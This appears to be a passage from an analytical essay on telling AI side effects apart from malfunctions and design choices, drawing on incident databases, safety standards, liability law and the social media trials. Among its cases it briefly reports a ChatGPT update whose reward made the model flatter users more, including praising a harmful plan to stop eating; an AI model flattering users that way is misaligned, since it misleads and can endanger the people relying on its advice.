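In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) studied what happened to other 911 calls when police began using ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. After ShotSpotter came to a district, officers took 22 per cent longer to set out and 13 per cent longer to arrive, and they were 9 per cent less likely to make an arrest. In a 2024 draft with almost the same estimates, Topper and Ferrazares put the delays at about one minute for setting out and two minutes for arriving.

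According to the draft, ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day in Chicago, and officers spent an average of 20 minutes investigating each one. Later data show that three or four officers usually went, which adds up to roughly 75 hours of police time a day. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if the alerts were using up officers' time.

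Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts, one after another, between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares could therefore compare the change in response times in districts that had just received it with the change in districts that had not. This method works if response times would otherwise have followed similar trends. The city started with its most violent districts and opened new police support centres at about the same time, so the comparison isn't perfect. About 45 per cent of arrival times were missing, probably because officers had not reported them, but dispatch times were complete.

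ShotSpotter is a clear case of integration harm only if it detects gunfire reliably. Its maker claimed 97 per cent accuracy, but no one had independently tested that figure when the draft appeared. Topper and Ferrazares cite two 2021 Chicago reports suggesting that many alerts were unproductive, but take no position themselves. If many alerts were false, some of the delay was due to AI failure rather than integration.

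Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem. By one estimate, people report only about 12 per cent of gunfire, so a system that caught every shot would send officers out very often. To avoid the delays, Chicago would have needed more officers or a lower priority for the alerts. The draft also found no significant change in gun-related arrests or the number of victims, so the system seems to have brought little benefit to offset the slower response.

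### Four search rankings in four categories

Hoffmann's examples include several systems that rank search results, and she places them in four different categories.

- The shopping sites Naver, Coupang and Amazon India allegedly rigged their rankings to favour their own products. This is harm by design.
- Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google then showed these pictures to anyone who searched for the phrase. This is misuse.
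- LinkedIn's search apparently favoured men's profiles over women's. This is an AI failure.
- Amazon's search showed products with false claims about vaccines above accurate ones. This is integration harm.

The shopping sites and the antisemitic groups clearly belong in different categories, because developers intended the harm from the sites and outsiders intended the harm from the groups. It is harder to explain why LinkedIn and Amazon are in different categories, since nobody seems to have wanted either result and both rankings may have promoted whatever their makers had coded them to promote. Hoffmann writes that Amazon's search had a "ranking bias", but she treats it as working normally because it was meant to show people popular and relevant products.

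Her definition of AI failure includes biased output, whatever caused the bias. On that definition, the American health score is a failure because it ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients, even though the score, like Amazon's search, did what its developers had built it to do. The Arkansas software is a failure in a stronger sense, because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. The state could correct those mistakes without changing what the software was supposed to calculate, whereas the maker of the health score had to choose a different quantity to predict.

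Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. She concludes that organisations keep using AI for tasks it can't yet perform reliably. That must be true of many of the 89, but some may involve systems that met a badly chosen objective, and her count doesn't separate these from systems that failed at their task.

An incident can also involve more than one mechanism. The health score could count as a failure of human oversight too, because doctors reviewed many of the enrolment decisions and corrected little or none of the bias.

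### Unclear intentions

Hoffmann admits that intention is a matter of degree. Some developers could not have foreseen the harm, while others were negligent or showed "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Outsiders seldom know enough about a company's decisions to tell these cases apart, so she treats harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise.

Facebook's ranking change is unusual because leaked memos give outsiders evidence of what the company knew. The memos show that the company had accepted some of the harm by April 2020, but not that it built the ranking for a harmful purpose, which harm by design requires. As the definitions are worded, the case would stay under integration harm even after that date, alongside cases where nobody knew about the harm. Hoffmann suggests that future work could use finer categories of intention.

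A second scheme, from researchers at MIT, would probably classify the Facebook case differently. It has a field for intent, which the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines as whether the harm was an "expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". A July 2026 copy of the page lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other.

When Facebook launched the change in January 2018, an employee had raised the spread of divisive posts as a possibility, but it was not really an expected outcome. By April 2020 it was expected, so the label would change from unintentional to intentional, although nobody at the company had started to want divisive posts. The MIT page describes the alternative to an expected outcome as "unintended consequences", but a consequence can be both expected and unintended, like the pain a dentist expects a filling to cause.

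The definition also doesn't specify who must expect the harm. In 2015, three years before the liver score came into use, a patient group's letter predicted its effect on younger patients, but the developers may have underestimated that effect. An editor would choose "intentional" if they went by the letter and "unintentional" if they went by the developers' apparent beliefs.

Strictly, the field records how a source presents the harm. This makes the job manageable for editors, who work mostly from news reports, but a newspaper and a company statement could lead to different labels for the same event. Just over 1 per cent of incidents are labelled "other", which is surprisingly few given that, in Hoffmann's experience, outsiders often can't tell what a developer intended.

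Another MIT field records whether a human or the AI mainly caused the harm. The cause is "human" if the harm results from people's actions, such as choosing poor training data, and "AI" if it results from the system's own decisions or outputs. The database labels 699 incidents "AI" and 281 "human". In all six cases a person chose the objective and a machine pursued it, so an editor could defend either label. "Human" would be more useful to someone who wants to prevent a repeat, because it draws attention to the choice of cost, engagement or a five-year limit.

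### Looking for a technical fault

The AI Incident Database also uses the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, meant to help engineers learn from earlier mistakes. An annotator records what the system was for, then how it worked, then the likely technical cause of the harm. News reports usually leave out technical details, so the annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their taxonomy with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and the software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew. The system's goal was translation, and its method was a neural network. The annotator infers from similar incidents and expert knowledge that the causes were limited training data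 and distributional bias (roughly, skewed data). Looking for a fault makes sense here, because software that translates a greeting as a threat has clearly gone wrong.

For the health score, an annotator might also choose the label "distributional bias", since the costs in its training data reflected lower spending on Black patients. But an engineer who read that label would probably collect more data, which would leave the bias in place.

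Pittaras and McGregor do allow for faults in a system's specifications, so an annotator could record that the developer had chosen the wrong quantity to predict. In practice annotators seem to look elsewhere. In a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known causes were these:

| Known technical failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 |
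| Lack of transparency | 42 |
| Distributional bias | 39 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 |

None of these labels refers to a poorly chosen objective. The first, generalization failure, is close to the opposite, because it means a system stopped performing its task well under new conditions.

The database's editors know about this limitation. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that the scheme's focus on technical causes is "in tension" with the database's wider scope, which includes harm "without technical failings". They conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. Leaving them unlabelled is better than inventing a fault, but it keeps them out of a feature that uses GMF labels to show developers past incidents involving similar goals, methods or failures. A developer building a new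 risk score would not find a similar but unlabelled incident there.

### What counts as an incident

The broader definitions of an AI incident cover harm from systems that work as specified. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition used by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An event is an incident if an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and a hazard if it only "could plausibly lead to" harm. The cause can be the system's development or use, so a malfunction isn't necessary. The EU's AI Act likewise defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain grave harms, such as death or a breach of fundamental rights law. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out.

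The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". Hoffmann's project was stricter and required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Such a link is fairly easy to show for a patient whose score was too low, but much harder to show for X's feed, where the harm may depend on politicians learning to write angrier posts and readers coming to dislike each other over several years. The OECD's definition could include the feed because it covers harm caused "indirectly".

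Even with a broad definition of an incident, editors need an event to record. Paeth and colleagues describe the difficulty of handling harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Their example is YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. The editors include such incidents but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. The harm from the science careers advertisement is also hard to observe in one person. Men saw the advertisement 28 per cent more often, but no woman could know she had missed it.

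Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found another obstacle when they studied 499 incidents from two databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one, AIAAIC, also requires it to be "sudden", so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear. Of the six cases, ChatGPT's update fits this definition best, because users got a different model from one day to the next. Facebook's ranking change also had a launch date, but the harm grew gradually as publishers and parties adapted to it.

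Li and colleagues look for "sociotechnical failure modes", which include the ways that a system's creators, its users or the society around it cause harm. A case can therefore fit their scheme even if nothing in the software broke, though they still call it a failure. The scheme is limited to AI that generates text, images, audio or video, so ChatGPT's update is the only one of the six cases it covers.

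Hoffmann expects the databases to under-represent integration harm because they depend on journalists, who prefer striking events and topics already in the news. A late shift schedule or a slower police car is less likely to be reported than a deepfake. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how common side effects are, and are probably too low.

### Categories for future risks

Some schemes classify AI risks whether or not they have happened yet. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. General-purpose AI means models like the ones behind chatbots, so the report does not cover the liver score or the advertising auction. The flattering update could go under malfunctions, because the model gave unreliable advice. It could also go under systemic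 risks if the main concern is how depending on a flattering adviser affects people's judgment.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of very capable AI sorts risks into four groups. Misuse is harm that a user intends. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against its developer's wishes. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing that it will. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single party could have prevented the harm by behaving differently.

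The health score would be a mistake in this sense, although a definition based on what the system knew is hard to apply to a formula. The price effect in job advertisements looks structural, since it takes both a shop and a careers website to produce it. But Meta runs the auction, and its correction system for housing advertisements shows that one company can do a good deal about the problem. DeepMind's paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and largely leaves mistakes and structural risks to other methods, so it offers little guidance on side effects like these.

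In 2023, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell instead sorted large-scale AI risks into six types, based on who is responsible and what they intended. Two types cover deliberate use of AI as a weapon, by criminals or by states. The other four are harm for which no single creator is accountable, AI with a much bigger impact than its makers expected, AI with a worse impact than they expected, and wilful indifference. In cases of wilful indifference, a company knowingly lets its product cause widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal, such as profit.

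Of these schemes, only this one has a separate category for harm that somebody knew about but did not want. Facebook's ranking began in the worse-than-expected category. Whether it later moved into wilful indifference depends on how one judges Zuckerberg's decision of April 2020. "Indifference" seems too strong for someone who was willing to test a remedy, but it is closer than "unintentional". Hoffmann describes much the same attitude as "reckless disregard", but she mentions it as a difficulty rather than making it a category.

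### A codebook that ignores whether the system worked

Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models classify 9,001 incidents from three databases, following a written codebook. The models had to decide, among other things, whether the harm arose from the use the provider intended or from misuse. They were to judge this by the use itself, "not on whether the system worked". Harm from a system's "errors, bias or design" counts as within its purpose, and turning a working system to harmful ends counts as misuse.

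All six cases are within purpose by this test, as are the Arkansas errors, so the label can't separate a side effect from a malfunction. It does rule out misuse, and it avoids Hoffmann's problem with bias. The health score is the least certain of the six, but "within purpose" is the better label. The codebook defines a system's purpose by what the provider presents it as being for, and Optum had sold the product to hospitals for assessing patients' health risks. However, Optum complained that the hospital had used the score incorrectly. An annotator who accepted this could label the case as misuse by the hospital, since the codebook allows for misuse by an organisation that means no harm.

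A separate label records whether the harm first arose from the system's capability (its own outputs, including biased ones), its interaction with people, or the wider systems around it, such as labour markets or public debate. The codebook calls the last group systemic, and a harm "that exists only in aggregate" belongs there. The two language models agreed less on this label than on the type of risk. They scored between 0.73 and 0.80 on this label and between 0.88 and 0.90 on the type of risk, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

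Allmendinger and colleagues then checked whether companies had told investors about these risks. They used 1,901 incidents for which they had a company's financial filings from before and after. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security breaches. They did so for 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the information environment or a concentration of power.

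One of the missing incidents closely resembles the Facebook case. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but filings by Google's parent company mentioned no such risk before or afterwards. Companies only have to disclose risks that matter to investors, and damage to public debate rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. An investor who relied on these filings would learn much more about software failures than about the harm done by software that works.

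### The six cases compared

The table applies four of the schemes to the six cases. Its entries follow from the published definitions and the facts of each case, and are not the databases' own labels.

| Case | Hoffmann's mechanism | MIT intent | Technical failure under GMF | Where the harm arose, under the codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's feed | Integration harm | Unintentional until X understood the effect of angry replies, then intentional | None | Systemic |
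| Facebook's ranking change | Integration harm | Unintentional in 2018, intentional by April 2020 | None | Systemic |
| American health score | AI failure (bias) | Unintentional | Distributional bias, or a fault in the specification | Capability |
| UK liver score (age effect) | AI failure (bias) or integration harm | Depends on whose expectation counts | None, or a fault in the specification | Capability |
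| Job advertisements (price effect) | Integration harm | Unintentional | None | Systemic |
| ChatGPT's update | AI failure | Unintentional | A fault in the specification (the reward) | Capability |

All six cases meet the definition of a side effect, but each scheme splits them between categories. Hoffmann's mechanisms and the codebook divide them in much the same way. The health score and ChatGPT gave a bad result to an identifiable person, which looks like an error. The feeds and the advertisements did no obvious wrong in any single instance, because nobody could show that the software should have placed a particular Facebook post or advertisement differently. The classifications therefore depend partly on how visible the harm is, and may be a weaker guide to whether the system departed from its objective.

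ChatGPT's update also counts as a failure because Hoffmann includes systems that get worse, and the new model flattered people more than the one it replaced. OpenAI could restore the old version and compare the two. This reason doesn't apply to the liver score, because the British health service has no earlier version without a five-year limit to compare it with.

The liver score is difficult to classify because people disagree about whether the age effect is a bias. Those who want to prevent the most deaths would say the ranking contains no error, while those who want to save the most years of life would call it biased. An editor can't choose between "failure" and "integration harm" without taking a side. The error in predictions for cancer patients was probably a malfunction and would need a separate entry.

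The entry for job advertisements covers only the effect of price. When Facebook showed lumber jobs mostly to men, the likely cause was its prediction of who would respond. Hoffmann would presumably class that as an AI failure because the prediction was biased, and the codebook would put it under capability. A woman who did not see an advertisement could not tell whether price or prediction was the cause. A journalist reporting on the skewed audience might not know either, and an editor working from the journalist's article would have to guess.

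For X and Facebook, only the MIT label changes over time, and it changes because of what the company learned, even though the algorithm may have stayed the same. An editor could enter the periods before and after as two incidents, but the databases generally treat a continuing harm as one. Under the codebook, later lawsuits, investigations and fines also belong to the original entry.

Some of these disagreements would be easier to settle if the entries recorded what each system was built to maximize or predict. Annotators using the codebook record the provider's stated purpose, and GMF has a field for goals, but these goals are broad tasks such as "Content Recommendation". None of the fields described here is specifically for the coded objective. A GMF annotator who knew that the health score predicted next year's costs could mention it in the free-text comments, but someone searching by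 category would be unlikely to find it there.

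## Tests for separating a side effect from a malfunction and from a design choice

An investigator first needs to know what the system was coded to maximize, which incident databases have no field for. Comparing the system's behaviour with that objective shows whether the harm came from a malfunction. Deciding whether a side effect has become a design choice takes evidence of what the company knew, when it knew, and whether it turned down a workable alternative. Engineers and courts made similar distinctions for cars and chemical plants long before anyone applied them to feeds and risk scores.

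### Malfunction: behaviour against the coded objective

One test is to imagine that the system met its coded objective perfectly and check whether the harm would still occur. Suppose a bug makes a score meant to predict medical costs ignore dialysis bills. Dialysis patients get scores that are too low, and fixing the bug corrects them, so this is a malfunction. Ruth, the invented patient whose care cost less than her illness would suggest, was excluded even though the software predicted her costs exactly, so her exclusion was a side effect. The same score could harm both kinds of patients at once, so an investigator would have to check each patient's case separately.

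Malfunctions are harder to identify in learned models because all their predictions are slightly wrong. If a patient costs more than the model predicted, that alone doesn't show a malfunction, since the best possible model with the same inputs might have made the same error.

The car industry has separate standards for hazards with and without a fault. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, which may happen because the specification left something out or because a working part has limits, like a camera that performs poorly in fog. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system for the known hazards and test it to find unknown ones,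 so their job includes looking for side effects.

American product law has a comparable division. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law, which many courts follow, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states add or substitute a test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Software fits this division awkwardly because a bug departs from what the programmers intended, like a manufacturing defect, but is present in every copy, like a design defect.

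These tests don't all separate the categories in the same way. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which a car's automatic emergency brake causes a crash by stopping the car unnecessarily.

| Cause | ISO standard | Likely defect in American law | Result of comparing behaviour with the coded objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badly fitted wire in one car triggers the brake | ISO 26262 | Manufacturing | Malfunction |
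| A radar in working order mistakes a metal bridge for a stopped car | ISO 21448 | Design | Malfunction, since the software was supposed to detect obstacles |
| The software correctly detects a plastic bag and brakes, because its specification says to brake for any object | ISO 21448 | Design | Side effect |

The radar case is harder to classify. ISO 21448 groups it with the plastic bag case because nothing is broken in either, but the two need different remedies. Better detection would solve the radar's problem with bridges, but the car would still brake for bags. The health score is like the bag case because greater accuracy would not fix it either.

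Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a more general model of accidents in which no part fails, and it treats safety as a matter of control. People, software, managers and regulators each have to keep a system within certain limits, and an accident happens when their combined control is inadequate, perhaps because nobody wrote down one of the limits. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a chemical reactor run by a computer. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer had just added a catalyst and was starting to increase the cooling water when a gearbox ran low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a trickle, as instructed. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

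Roel Dobbe (2025) applied Leveson's work to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first International AI Safety Report. Dobbe argues that the report, a review by 96 experts, confused safety with reliability. Reliability is a property of a component, such as a model, whereas safety depends on the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model. Accidents can happen even when every part is reliable, and a well-designed system can be safe despite unreliable parts. For example, weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

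Dobbe also objects to the review defining safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. The auction for job advertisements shows why that definition is too narrow. No single decision to show an advertisement to a man instead of a woman is a harmful output, and the skew appears only when somebody counts all the decisions.

### What changes for software in the EU

European law will soon make "it worked as designed" a much weaker answer when software causes harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. It covers software on devices and in the cloud, and it treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9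 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Germany has taken significant steps to implement them, while Spain is at an early stage, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts are to judge this by what the public at large can expect, not by the product's fitness for use. A manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Whether something malfunctioned still affects how much the victim has to prove. After an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use, courts must presume a defect. The victim of a side effect doesn't get that presumption, but if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult,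 she only has to show that a defect was likely.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and loss of property or personal data. Discrimination and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A European woman who was never shown a job advertisement would therefore have no claim under the directive, nor would someone who came to dislike the other political party because of a feed. Someone who became ill after a chatbot praised her plan to stop eating might have a claim if she could show that the praise contributed to her illness.

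Old products can come under the new rules, because a substantial change through an update, or through an AI system's continuous learning, makes a product count as new. For a feed that changes every few weeks, lawyers will probably argue about which update was substantial. The British liver score is outside the directive in any case. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed that the UK's own strict liability rules should cover software. The Commission's final report is not expected until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

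### Design choice: what the company knew, and when

Distinguishing a side effect from a design choice requires different evidence, since the system may behave identically in both cases. A harm becomes part of a design choice when the people in charge know about it, have a workable alternative and keep the existing design anyway. Both knowledge and an alternative are required. OpenAI could have gone back to the previous version from the first day of its flattering update, but it had only a vague warning of the harm. A company that knows about a harm but can remedy it only by withdrawing the product is an intermediate case. Keeping the product is still a decision, and whether it is a bad one depends on how serious the harm is and how much people need the product.

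Any judgment that a harm is a side effect or a design choice has to state the date it applies to, because a company's knowledge and alternatives change. For example, a navigation company that routes lorries down an unsuitable street does not know about the problem in the first year, before complaints arrive. By the fifth year, it knows and may also have a way to mark the street as unsuitable, so calling the harm unintended would be too lenient.

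A researcher at a company may know something that the executives don't, and the executives may prefer not to hear it. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid liability by doing no research. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. The period runs for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which for cloud software means as long as it is running. A manufacturer still unaware of a defect in the fifth year cannot use this defence if the evidence was available by then. Individual countries may remove the defence for particular types of product.

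This standard sets the date by which a company should have known about the harm, while a memo or a meeting shows the date by which it did know. Between those dates, the company may have been negligent, but it wasn't choosing the harm.

It is also easy to misjudge the alternative in hindsight. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better product or an update exists or is released later. American plaintiffs often have to present the better design themselves. In either system, the alternative should have been feasible at the time and should keep most of what made the product useful. For example, Facebook could have ended the spread of hostile posts by closing the News Feed, but that option is of little use in judging how the feed ranked posts.

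### Whether "unintended" is an excuse

Some critics reject the distinction between a side effect and a design choice. They argue that people at a company chose every objective, whether cost, engagement or approval, and decided to sell the resulting system, so calling the harm unintended excuses them.

Dobbe makes a narrower version of this argument. The first International AI Safety Report discussed the serious risks of malfunctions "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Dobbe points out that it left unclear whose intentions mattered. A layperson can't be expected to spot a flaw in a model. But once a type of malfunction is known to occur in use, developers can foresee it, and he thinks whoever develops or deploys the system is then responsible for preventing it. Calling the result "unintended harm" could shift that responsibility onto users who could not have prevented it.

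His argument is about malfunctions, but it applies at least as well to side effects. A developer may foresee a bug without knowing where it is, whereas the developer of a cost-based score knows what the score predicts. But developers can choose an objective without choosing all its consequences. The people who picked medical cost as a label presumably knew they were predicting cost, but they may not have known that this would rank sick Black patients behind healthier White ones.

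The better reason for keeping the term "side effect" is that harms nobody sought need different remedies. If a developer makes an app to produce fake nude pictures of real people, the harm is the app's purpose. A developer blocked from using one technique will look for another, so bans and prosecution are more useful. The maker of the health score had no reason to want the bias. When it tried a different label with the researchers, most of the excess illness among Black patients disappeared, and the product still did its job. In a case like that, a measurement is the first thing to ask for, and punishment may add little.

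Harms that a company knowingly accepts need a different remedy. The company doesn't want the harm, but it does want what comes with it, such as more comments. Information alone won't change its mind, but fines, liability or an outside inspector might.

Calling a harm "unintended" is not a defence. Negligence law mostly deals with harm that nobody meant to cause, and strict liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Critics are right that companies use the word as if it settled the question of blame. Writers can avoid this by saying who didn't intend the harm and up to what point that was true.

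### The American trials over social media design

Thousands of American lawsuits allege that social media companies knowingly sought to addict children. The first to reach a verdict was brought by a young woman known as K.G.M. On 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube. The jury found the companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes the fault as designing the services to be addictive.

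The plaintiffs in these cases blame features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, which keeps loading content as the user scrolls. Nobody claims that the software malfunctioned. The plaintiffs focus on features partly because American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

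The word "addictive" covers both long hours of use and illnesses such as depression and eating disorders. Long hours are close to what an engagement-ranked feed is coded to produce, so they are hardly a side effect. No company gains from the illnesses, which, if the plaintiffs are right, are side effects of a design that met its objective very well.

No other case in the Los Angeles series had reached a verdict by early November. One plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped her remaining claims against Meta, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a second trial began in late October, but Meta settled with the second of the two plaintiffs on 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days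 after Meta* (2026).

Meta also settled with nearly every state and territory in August, several days into a trial in California. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the settlement at $17.1 billion, while *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, and plaintiffs can seldom get such changes from a jury.

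Settlements make it harder to determine when a company made a design choice. They keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, as The Straits Times points out. Such testimony and documents are the best evidence of what a company knew. The states settled a day after the head of Instagram testified and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty, $25 billion, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. This penalty had little to do with design, because Meta would not have broken the rule against misleading users if it had described the same product honestly. Meta said it would appeal.

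### The European proceedings on platform design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A platform can break the law by failing to assess those risks, even if nobody proves an injury to a particular person. The European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, had reached only preliminary findings on addictive design by mid-November 2026.

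The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and issued preliminary findings in July 2026. It faulted infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In September, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts were moving faster. A spokesperson replied that the Commission would not accept a deal with "just one or two safety measures" and had no satisfactory offer, Eunews (2026) reported.

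In February the European Commission objected to TikTok features such as infinite scroll, which it thought could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called this account "categorically false". On 6 November the Commission issued findings on the recommendation algorithm. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed supplies, and the Commission warns in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that these "rabbit holes" can damage mental health.

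This proceeding against TikTok comes closest to a side effect in the sense used here, because the Commission objects to what the feed optimizes. The Commission found that the "not interested" button may not be enough, since the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to users' requests to see less of something. It wants TikTok to stop using watch time to choose videos and rely more on what users say they prefer, as the Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported in *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. That would change the coded objective, while removing infinite scroll would not.

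TikTok rejects these findings too, saying they distort how the platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can now examine the evidence and reply. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has also proposed banning some features without requiring an argument about whether they cause harm. Its KIDS Act, published on 17 September, would ban infinite scroll and other addictive features outright, though adoption is unlikely before 2028, according to The Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026). A ban on infinite scroll is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a page ends. The weights in a ranking formula are harder to see, and a company could comply with the ban without changing them.

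### The cost-based health score under both tests

The health score did not malfunction, because the harm would have remained even if the score had predicted cost perfectly. Under ISO 21448, the fault was in the specification. An American court would have to treat it as a question of design, and a plaintiff could point to an unusually good alternative, because the manufacturer itself tested one.

The test for a design choice depends on when the manufacturer should have known about the side effect and when it did know. The earlier research on unequal spending was publicly available, so by the EU's standard of accessible knowledge the manufacturer should have known before it sold the product. The first evidence that it did know dates from when it repeated the researchers' analysis, some time before October 2019. Shortly afterwards it had a workable alternative, the label that combined health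 with cost. It is unclear from the published study whether the company kept selling the product with the old label for choosing patients after that. If it did, keeping the old label was a design choice.

The same question applies to hospitals from October 2019, when the study became public. A hospital that used the old score for the same purpose in 2020, without checking it against its own records, could no longer hold the vendor solely responsible.

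### Facebook's ranking under both tests

Facebook's ranking was mostly not a malfunction, since a version that predicted comments perfectly would have promoted insults at least as much. The failure to demote posts with enormous scores was a malfunction, and an investigator should record it separately.

Whether the rest was a design choice depends on the date and the part of the formula. Neither condition was met in January 2018. By April 2020, when Zuckerberg declined to apply the remedy widely if that would materially reduce the metric, both were met for the points that a post earned from predicted comments and reshares further down the chain. The extra weight on angry reactions is a less clear case, because the evidence that removing it would work came only after Facebook had removed it.

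The "meaningful social interactions" metric was itself in dispute, so Facebook's defenders couldn't show that the April 2020 remedy was unworkable just by saying it might have reduced that metric. If a company may reject any alternative that lowers the number it is optimizing, no alternative to a bad objective will count as workable. A fairer test would compare the harm with what users and the business would actually have lost, but nobody seems to have measured those losses before the decision.

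Neither American injury law nor the new EU directive offers much to people harmed by such a ranking, because angrier politics is not an injury to any particular person. The DSA fits better because it requires platforms to assess risks that include effects on public debate and elections. The DSA did not exist in 2020. If it had been in force when the November 2018 memo on negative comments was written, a risk assessment would have had to address that kind of evidence, and Facebook would have had to give the regulator an answer about a year and a half before Zuckerberg's decision.
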